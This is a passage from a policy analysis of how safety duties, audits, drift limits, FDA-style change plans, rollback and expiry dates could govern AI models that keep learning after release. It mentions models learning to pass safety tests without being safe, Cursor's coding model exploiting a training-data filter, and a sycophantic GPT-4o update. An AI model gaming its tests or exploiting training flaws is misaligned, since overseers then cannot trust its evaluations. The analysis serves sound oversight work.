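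The threshold works less well for smaller models. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would. A small model that learned from the right users could therefore become much more capable while adding little to its training compute. When versions of a model have separate weights, it is also unclear whether to count compute for each version or for all of them together. If each of a million versions used $10^{17}$ operations a night, together they would use $10^{26}$ in 1,000 nights, while a single version would take 2.7 million years.

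Modification triggers would work for a shared model only if the rule compared each version with a fixed one, as Google's framework does. If each customer's version had its own weights, the company would have to measure every version. This might be possible for a narrow product such as the hiring tool in the EU example, where software could check each version against the same two limits before it went into use. No similar check exists for a general assistant, because there are too many things it might have learned.

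Calendar reports are the most robust of the duties that produce evidence about the model, because they do not depend on anyone noticing a change. But if a model updated nightly, there would be about 180 versions between reports six months apart. For separate weights, a report could include at most a sample and a limit like the 1% above.

Whether audits would fail depends on what the auditor examines. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that auditors would need continuous access to the current weights and to the data the model is learning from. That is true for auditors who test the model. The Illinois audit instead checks whether a company has kept its promises, so it would still work if the laboratory held the records, but much less well if the weights were on customers' own computers.

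Goemans and colleagues and Wilf-Townsend disagree about rules that target companies instead of models. Goemans and colleagues think a company's internal policies and review bodies can help catch capability gains that model tests miss. Wilf-Townsend expects such rules to become less effective once models change after release. Who is right depends on where the learning happens. If the laboratory hosts the model and chooses what it learns from, a framework can continue to govern those choices after release. If users run their own copies, the framework can cover only the starting model and the software that lets it learn.

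### Reasons to expect less trouble

An AI company would probably ship updates in batches that it could test first, as Cursor does with its coding models. This is the main reason no duty would fail completely for a shared model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative objects that a model tested continuously might learn from the tests how to pass them without being safe. A company can mostly prevent this by keeping its own test conversations out of the training data. Conversations with outside researchers who test the product through ordinary accounts would be harder to exclude.

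If a bad update got through, the company could also restore an earlier version. *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, an online essay, treats control over updates, including the ability to undo them, as one of the two properties that most affect the risk from systems that learn, along with whether people can read what the system has stored. But somebody would have to notice the problem first, and restoring old weights would not change copies on users' own computers.

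Keeping a system fixed carries risks too. In *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that a system should never stop learning if it works in a complicated environment and gets reliable feedback. They point out that after release, a system's own actions can change its environment, as when recommendations shape what users like. Outside conditions and people's goals also shift, and events happen that training never covered. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed controller failed as friction increased, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

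Their best real example is Lyft, the ride-hailing company. In 2021 it began using a program that learned from the results of matching drivers with riders, and it credited the program with more than $30 million in extra revenue a year. Lyft first tested the program by alternating between matching methods in live use, to check that the new one was safe and worked better. Its researchers still wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

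This argument is strong for a pendulum or a ride-hailing service, where failures are visible and the feedback measures roughly what people want. It is weaker for dangerous capabilities, because a frozen model does not get better at designing a pathogen when the world changes. A frozen model can become easier to misuse as people find new jailbreaks, but the developer can respond with a discrete update. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining is a form of adaptation. They object that people, not the system, usually decide when to retrain, but that decision gives safety assessors a chance to test the new version. The argument also requires feedback that the developer can trust, and the sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that users' approval is not always reliable.

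Continual learning might also amount to little more than better memory, as Wilf-Townsend acknowledges. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, write that the field largely treats it as a problem of managing the model's context. *angles of attack for continual learning safety* cites an informal Twitter poll in which most respondents expected the first AI that could step into an office job to learn by saving text files. But *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that changing the weights could let a model form new abstractions, which notes alone might not do.

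If memory were enough for continual learning, the weights would not change after testing, and people could read and delete what the system had learned. Most tests of the model alone would then remain valid. But the sampling problem would remain because each user's memory is different. A test of 300 accounts with full memories would leave the same 1% uncertainty about a million others. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends testing whole histories of use because memory settings and instructions can change what a fixed model does from one session to the next. ChatGPT already poses this problem, since it has a memory feature and more than a billion weekly users.

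## How could safety duties be written to hold for systems that keep learning?

Legislators and companies can choose from at least seven kinds of clause. No single clause could cover both one model that learns every night and a million personal versions of it. Most of the seven kinds already exist in some form, in the frameworks and laws described so far or in American rules on medical devices. The table gives an invented example of each.

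| Option | Sample clause | Who must comply | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Every six months, repeat the full assessment on the version in use, with new tests. | The company that hosts the model | Dated results for a stored version |
| Limit on cumulative change | Do not serve a version that has moved beyond the stated limits since the last full assessment until you have assessed it in full. | The company that updates the weights | Scores for both versions on the same tests |
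| Permission in advance | You may make the changes in your approved plan without asking again, if each one passes the plan's tests. | The company that updates the weights | The plan and the test results for each change |
| Update process | Before you switch learning on, show that it stays within limits even when users try to corrupt it. | Whoever designs and runs the learning | Simulated learning runs; records of data and filters |
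| System | Test the product as customers use it, with memory, saved skills, tools and filters, and again when you change any of them. | The company that sells the product | Results with empty and full memories |
| Company | Make one senior person responsible for changes after release, and have an outsider check your records every year. | The developer or host | Internal records and an audit report |
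| Expiry, logs and rollback | This assessment lapses after six months. Keep a record of every update, and be able to restore the last assessed version within a day. | The company that hosts the model | Stored versions, an update log and a rehearsed rollback |

### Reassessment by calendar

A calendar clause is the easiest to enforce, because a regulator can see at once whether a report has arrived. The EU's Code of Practice already sets a six-month deadline, and Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports on a similar schedule. The sample clause is stricter than Anthropic's policy because it requires new tests each time, which would mean two full assessments a year for every model in service, including old ones that few people use.

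A company that knows the date of an assessment could slow the model's learning beforehand, or return to a more cautious version for a few weeks. To prevent this, the assessor could pick a random night from the previous six months and test the weights stored that night. This would work well for a shared model, though a sudden change could still go unexamined for months. If each user had separate weights, the assessor could test only a sample of them.

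### A limit on cumulative change

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests "drift bounds", which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that assessors tested. A model that exceeded the bound would automatically need a new evaluation.

The limit works only if the baseline stays fixed, as it does in Google's framework. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains a similar rule in American medical device law. Manufacturers can bring many devices to market by showing that they are equivalent to an older one. If the older device has since changed under an approved plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the version from before those changes. The changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in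 a later submission. A clause for AI models could likewise let a full assessment reset the baseline, but not a company's own nightly checks.

Nightly checks also produce false alarms. If a test wrongly signals a change on 5% of nights, a model that has not changed will set it off about nine times in 180 nights, and staff may start to ignore it. Some statistical methods limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole period, however often someone checks. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe one that combines a small set of reliable labels with many synthetic ones to detect harmful shifts. A company could still avoid setting off an alarm by choosing tests on which its model's results were unlikely to change.

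With separate weights, a measure of change would help assessors decide where to look. Suppose 100 of a million personal versions are unsafe, and 80 of those are among the 10,000 versions that have changed most. If assessors test 300 versions at random from the whole million, they have about a 3% chance of finding an unsafe one. If they take the 300 from the 10,000 most changed, the chance is

$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^{300} \approx 0.91.$$

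This assumes that unsafe versions tend to be the ones that have changed most, and that the company can measure how much each version has changed in the relevant respect.

### What would the limit measure?

No agreed measure exists of how far a general model's dangerous capabilities have drifted. The share of weights changed is the simplest candidate, but a poor one. GPT-6 Astra's edits to a small model greatly raised its mathematics score, yet a rule allowing changes to 1% of the weights would have permitted them.

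A company could instead compare the two versions' answers to a fixed sample of ordinary requests, but this could miss an important change. If one request in 10,000 concerns weapons and the new version answers only those requests differently, the average change would be 0.01%, which any sensible limit would allow.

Directly testing for dangerous abilities is better but slower, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Goemans and colleagues call a model's absolute ceiling "an increasingly elusive target". They note that developers increasingly ask what someone with given resources could get out of a model in a given time. A clause could adopt this approach by specifying, for example, a skilled programmer with two weeks and $10,000. Results would be easier to compare between versions, but no company could run such a trial every night. Goemans and colleagues also call for better ways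 to measure gains from outside the base model, such as from tools.

The closest recent attempt at a running measure is CENTRY, the framework that Banerjee and Raju proposed in November 2026. They define risk as expected harm,

$$R = \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)\,p(\omega),$$

where $p(\omega)$ is the probability of an outcome and $L(\omega)$ is the harm it would do. CENTRY predicts how a deployed system will interact with its surroundings and compares the prediction with what happens. From any surprises, it estimates how much risk comes from the data, the hardware and the model. If the estimate for one of them is too high, it restricts the system's use of that component.

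Banerjee and Raju acknowledge that CENTRY does not measure harm or its probability directly, and they call the three-way split a first approximation. Because the estimates come from the system's interactions, they might miss an ability that nobody has used yet. CENTRY is therefore closer to a monitoring method than a measure of dangerous capability.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hopes researchers will eventually be able to check, after every batch of updates, whether the internal mechanisms behind a model's refusals are still there. This could use fewer resources than testing thousands of answers and might give an earlier warning. But the initiative says the tools do not exist yet. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also found that an internal direction linked to refusal could shift in a model that had become safer.

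For now, a limit on change would have to consist of several numbers, such as a score on hacking tasks and a refusal rate. Either can change without the other, so a single combined score could hide a serious change in one of them.

### Permission in advance for medical devices

A manufacturer normally needs the FDA's authorization before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, American law has also let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without asking again. FDA reissued its guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, but it describes the process in detail:

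1. The manufacturer describes a limited number of specific changes. It states how often it will make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same change or each hospital or patient a different one. For automatic changes, FDA suggests setting boundaries on how far they can go.
2. It writes a protocol for making each change. This covers how it will collect data and keep the test data away from training, when and how it will retrain the model, how it will test the result, and how it will release the update, inform users and monitor the device.
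3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it finds problems that the manufacturer can't resolve, it may authorize the device without the plan.
5. The manufacturer tests each new version against both the original device and the previous version. If a version fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, it records the failure and does not release the version.

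A manufacturer that departs from its plan generally breaks the law, and the FDA can seek to seize the device or to obtain an injunction. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission.

The FDA has authorized plans of this kind for real products. An early one came with Caption Guidance, software authorized in 2020 that helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The hypothetical examples in the FDA guidance show more clearly how a plan works.

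In one of the guidance's examples, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of real emergencies it detects) stays within a set margin of the original device's. The guidance leaves the figures blank, but if the original sensitivity were 90% and the margin two percentage points, no series of updates could take the sensitivity below 88%, because each retrained version is compared with the original.

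In a second version of the example, the retrained software can predict instability before it begins, which the original could not do. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability, but it needs a new submission because the plan did not cover the ability or specify how to test it. A general model that gains an unplanned ability poses a very similar problem. In the example, however, the manufacturer notices the new ability and has a commercial reason to report it, while a company whose coding assistant had become better at breaking into networks would have no such reason.

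The approach transfers well to a narrow product with shared weights, and the FDA's treatment of local changes could extend it to separate versions, such as one for each of 200 hospitals. It would be much harder to use for a general assistant, because the changes in a plan must stay within the device's intended use, and a general assistant has no similar limit. The provider of the hosted coding assistant could still ask for permission to let it learn new programming libraries and teams' style preferences, with a fixed limit on its scores on hacking tests. Any other kind of learning would need a new review.

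Advance permission costs a company more before release and less afterwards, but the regulator needs enough expert staff to judge the company's plan for changes. A company could try to evade the rule by writing a very broad plan. The FDA can refuse such a plan, whereas under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, the provider of a hiring tool judges its own range of changes.

### Colorado's clause on continued learning

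Colorado's 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, included a similar permission for systems that make or heavily influence important decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan. A deployer had to assess the system's impact every year, and again within 90 days of an "intentional and substantial modification", defined as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination.

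A change that resulted from the system's continued learning did not count if the deployer or its contractor had determined it in advance during the first impact assessment, and if the system's technical documentation included it.

In the EU, the company that makes a hiring tool decides which changes to plan for, but Colorado's clause left this to the retailer that used the tool. Colorado's approach makes some sense if each customer has its own weights, which learn from its recruiters, because the retailer knows its recruiters best. But few retailers could predict how a neural network would change. A retailer could also avoid a new assessment by describing the expected learning loosely, since no regulator had to approve the description. The clause would not have helped with dangerous capabilities, because the Act's definition concerned only discrimination.

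Legislators amended the Act in August 2025, but only to move its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026. A 2026 bill then proposed replacing it with a narrower law on automated decisions. That change probably removed the clause, so it is safer to treat the clause as a drafting model than as current law.

### Assessing the update process and its data

A regulator could also assess how a product learns, rather than assess each new version. Before switching learning on, the company would have to explain which data the model learns from, what earns a reward, which examples the software discards, and what stops a bad update. The company would then test the learning process with simulated users, including some who try to corrupt it, much as Pacchiardi and colleagues propose for testing how systems change over time.

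Cursor's experience suggests that reviewing the training process could find problems that a test of the weights would miss. Its coding model Composer learned to issue broken commands because the training process discarded examples that contained invalid commands. In its guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will limit the effect of excluding data for quality reasons. A reviewer who asked Cursor that question might have spotted the flaw before the model learned to exploit it. The FDA also asks what prevents someone from maliciously adding or deleting data.

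This is the most promising option for separate weights, because one learning process may govern all million versions. But the simulated users may not resemble the real ones, and finding no problems in 300 simulated histories would leave the same 1% uncertainty as finding none in a sample of 300 versions. Running long histories through a large model would be expensive, though the company would have to repeat the whole exercise only if it changed the learning process.

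A company might avoid the duty by calling its live product a test. CERRE notes that providers often send some users' requests to an updated version to gather feedback, or give selected customers a private preview. The EU AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. It sets rules under which high-risk systems can be tested that way, but seems to have no equivalent for general-purpose models. A clause on learning should therefore apply whenever a model learns from members of the public, whatever the company calls it.

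### Duties on the system and the company

A duty on the system would cover the changes that the state frontier laws mostly miss. The provider of the hosted coding assistant would have to run the same requests with an empty memory and with a realistically full one, and test the agent with a large library of saved scripts. It would also have to repeat the tests whenever it changed how the memory or the skill store worked.

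The clause should also cover safeguards. CERRE's proposed list of relevant changes includes replacing a filter, moving a safety threshold, and transferring responsibility for monitoring to another party. The 11-month gap in Anthropic's bioweapon filters was a safeguard failure, so a duty that covered only weights and memory would not have applied to it.

If each user has separate weights, a filter outside those weights can still be the same for everyone, so one thorough test of it would be evidence about all million versions. However, a filter can miss a request that the user has disguised. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes a similar separation inside the model, where stable components hold safety behavior and other components learn, but it says the idea is not fully developed.

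These tests would cost too much if they applied to every product that uses a language model. Goemans and colleagues say that most systems built on frontier models do not meaningfully advance what AI can do, so legislators could limit the duty to products that act without supervision or perform well on dangerous tasks. A company could try to evade the duty by getting the model, memory and agent software from different firms. Separate commercial memory services already exist. The clause should therefore bind the company that sells the finished product and require its suppliers to give that company the information it needs.

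A duty on the company would fill some of the gaps between tests, because it would make someone responsible for noticing changes that no clause lists. Illinois's yearly audit is the best existing model. It could be more useful if the law also set minimum requirements for the company's procedures, including a fixed baseline for comparing versions. Otherwise a company can write weak procedures and pass the audit by following them. Complying would mostly take staff time.

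The company duty works much the same way for shared and separate weights if the company hosts them, but it fails when a user runs a private copy at home. Goemans and colleagues also propose governing the cloud services on which frontier models run. Such rules could reach a firm that retrains a downloaded model on rented computers, but not one that uses its own.

### Logs, rollback and expiry dates

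A company that misses a reporting deadline may face a penalty, but its product stays in use. If its safety assessment had an expiry date, the company could no longer rely on the assessment after that date, and would have to return to a version whose assessment is still valid or stop the learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly suggests that assessors report how long they expect their results to hold.

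The date could depend on how fast the model changes. If the rules allow a score to move by at most $D$ points and it has recently moved by $r$ points a night, the assessment should last no more than

$$T = \frac{D}{r}$$

nights. With a limit of five points and a drift of 0.2 points a night, it would last 25 nights. With a drift of 0.02, the formula would give 250 nights, and the six-month maximum would apply instead. Past drift is not a reliable guide to a sudden change, so the company would still need its nightly tests.

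Rollback requires the company to keep old versions. OpenAI needed about a day to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o update, so a one-day limit for rollback is realistic for a shared model. Old versions of a shared model cost little to store, but separate weights for each user would take more space. If each user's changes took 100 megabytes, a million users would produce 100 terabytes a night, or 18,000 terabytes in 180 nights. A large company could afford this, but it might reasonably keep only weekly copies.

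Restoring an old personal version would also erase what it had learned about its user since then. Users might object, or export their version first. Unless the company knew which versions had the problem, it would have to reset everyone's.

A log should record what data went into each update, which tests the new version passed, and who approved it. The FDA guidance cites a requirement that manufacturers keep device records for the expected life of the device and for at least two years after its release. The EU AI Act's minimum for the logs of high-risk systems is six months. Keeping logs for two years would be more suitable for harm that develops slowly, but it would also prolong the privacy risk.

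### Cost, privacy and learning the tests

Frequent checks would cost small firms a larger share of their revenue. If two full assessments a year cost $1 million, a firm with $5 million in revenue would spend 20% of it on them, while a firm with $5 billion would spend 0.02%. Exempting small firms is the obvious solution, and the state laws already limit most duties to companies with revenues above $500 million.

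The exemption reduces safety, because small models can be more capable than their size suggests. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that used extra computing time to make a model with 4 billion weights perform as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini. A better rule might require small firms to run cheap automated tests, and to do a full assessment only if a test detects a dangerous change. Regulators could also let firms that use the same learning software share one assessment of it.

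Checks on personal versions would intrude on users' privacy. A version's weights may reveal what a user said in the conversations it learned from, even if the assessor never sees those conversations. Testing only volunteers' versions would protect privacy, but people who misuse the system are unlikely to volunteer. Software could instead run the tests automatically and report only whether a version passed. This would be less intrusive, but a user who controlled the computer running the tests could tamper with the result, and users would still have to trust the company to collect nothing else.

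Constant testing could also teach a model to pass the tests. A company can keep test conversations out of its training data, but the results can still influence which version it releases. Suppose the company produces 20 candidate versions each night, all of them unsafe, and each has a 5% chance of passing the safety test by luck. The chance that at least one passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

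If the company releases a version that passes, it will probably release an unsafe one that night, even if nobody tried to cheat. The FDA addresses this risk in its guidance by asking manufacturers that reuse test data how they will avoid learning too much about the data. For frontier models, an outside body could hold a sealed set of tests, replace the questions regularly, limit the number of attempts and record every failure. The company would then have to count the 19 versions that failed as well as the one that passed.
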